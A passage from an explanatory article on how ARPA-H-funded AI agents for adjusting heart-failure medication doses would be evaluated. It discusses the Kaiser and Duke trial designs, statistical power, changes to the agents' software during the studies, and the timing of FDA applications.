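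Harms that also occur in routine care are hard to compare unless they are common. If 1 percent of routine-care patients went to the emergency room with high potassium and the agent doubled that to 2 percent, the trial would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the difference. Kaiser would do better to compare potassium test results, because mild rises are more common and would give an earlier warning. But it would have to test both groups on the same schedule, or high potassium would appear more common in the group tested more often.

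### What Duke adds

Kaiser's patients belong to one integrated health system in Northern California, so they don't represent people in a county without a cardiologist well. Duke's consortium, SYMPHONY, is meant to reach more of those people through five large health systems with many rural patients, as well as separate rural clinics. Kaiser uses only Epic's record software, but ARPA-H says it will test agents on both Epic's and Oracle's. An agent that works well with one may misread medicine lists in the other.

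Duke Clinical Research Institute says the consortium will develop a process for testing many AI products, including the supervisory agents. A partner MedStar center specializes in human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it. It could examine whether clinicians still read the supervisory agent's warnings carefully at the end of a long day. Adam DeVore, a project investigator, led the AIM-POWER and VITAL-HF reports, so the team has experience with remote dose advice.

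Duke hasn't announced how many patients it will enroll or which outcome it will measure. Its announcement doesn't mention randomization either, but ARPA-H's solicitation requires the health systems' studies to be randomized. The American Heart Association's benchmarks can't replace a randomized group, because doctors may prescribe the agent to people who are healthier or more comfortable with technology.

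ARPA-H wants the health systems to run their studies independently but with standardized methods, which could allow researchers to combine the results. If Duke enrolled as many patients as Kaiser and both measured the same outcome, the combined studies could reliably detect a fall of about 3.1 percentage points from a 20 percent event rate. But the health systems will adapt the agents to their own needs. If Kaiser requires approval for every dose change and a rural clinic doesn't, the combined result would average two different kinds of care, so researchers should also report each health system's results separately.

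The agents may also change during the studies, because ARPA-H wants versions that can be improved remotely based on feedback from patients and clinicians. Developers should fix known dangers during a study, but frequent changes would make it unclear which version had produced the benefit. The health systems could allow safety fixes at any time, save other changes for scheduled dates, and record which version was used for each decision.

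### The FDA application comes before the trials

The companies must submit their FDA applications within 24 months of the contract award, or by about September 2028. The large randomized studies won't begin until about three months after that deadline. ARPA-H intends the data from the evaluator's comparison with cardiologists to meet the FDA's standards for use in an application, but the comparison is due to finish only about a month before the deadline.

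If the FDA decides in early 2029, Kaiser's trial may still be enrolling patients. The FDA could wait for the results, but ARPA-H hasn't announced a plan for that. Authorization before the trial ends could also interfere with it, because doctors could start prescribing the agent to patients in the routine-care group. The health systems would have to agree to keep those patients off the agent until the trial ended.

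The companies could collect some evidence before they apply, as Atman plans to do in shadow mode. If independent doctors reviewed 3,000 of the system's proposals and found no severe errors, such errors would probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of similar proposals. The reviewers would need to check the phone calls as well as the records.

A small randomized trial during the second year would add evidence about real treatment. If 30 percent of routine-care patients and 50 percent of the agent's patients reached their target doses, a trial with about 90 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 150 in each group could finish in six months and would also record potassium, kidney function, falls and faints. It would have to let the agent change some doses without prior approval, or the FDA would again have evidence only about assisted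 care. Even if none of the agent's 150 patients had a severe injury, the true rate could still be as high as 2 percent.

That might be enough for the FDA to authorize an agent with tight limits for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, where higher doses have a proven benefit. The FDA could require the company to keep reporting harms and to submit the large trials' results when they arrive. A six-month study of doses would not answer the main question for patients with preserved ejection fraction, so the FDA would have good reason to wait for the randomized studies before extending the authorization to them.
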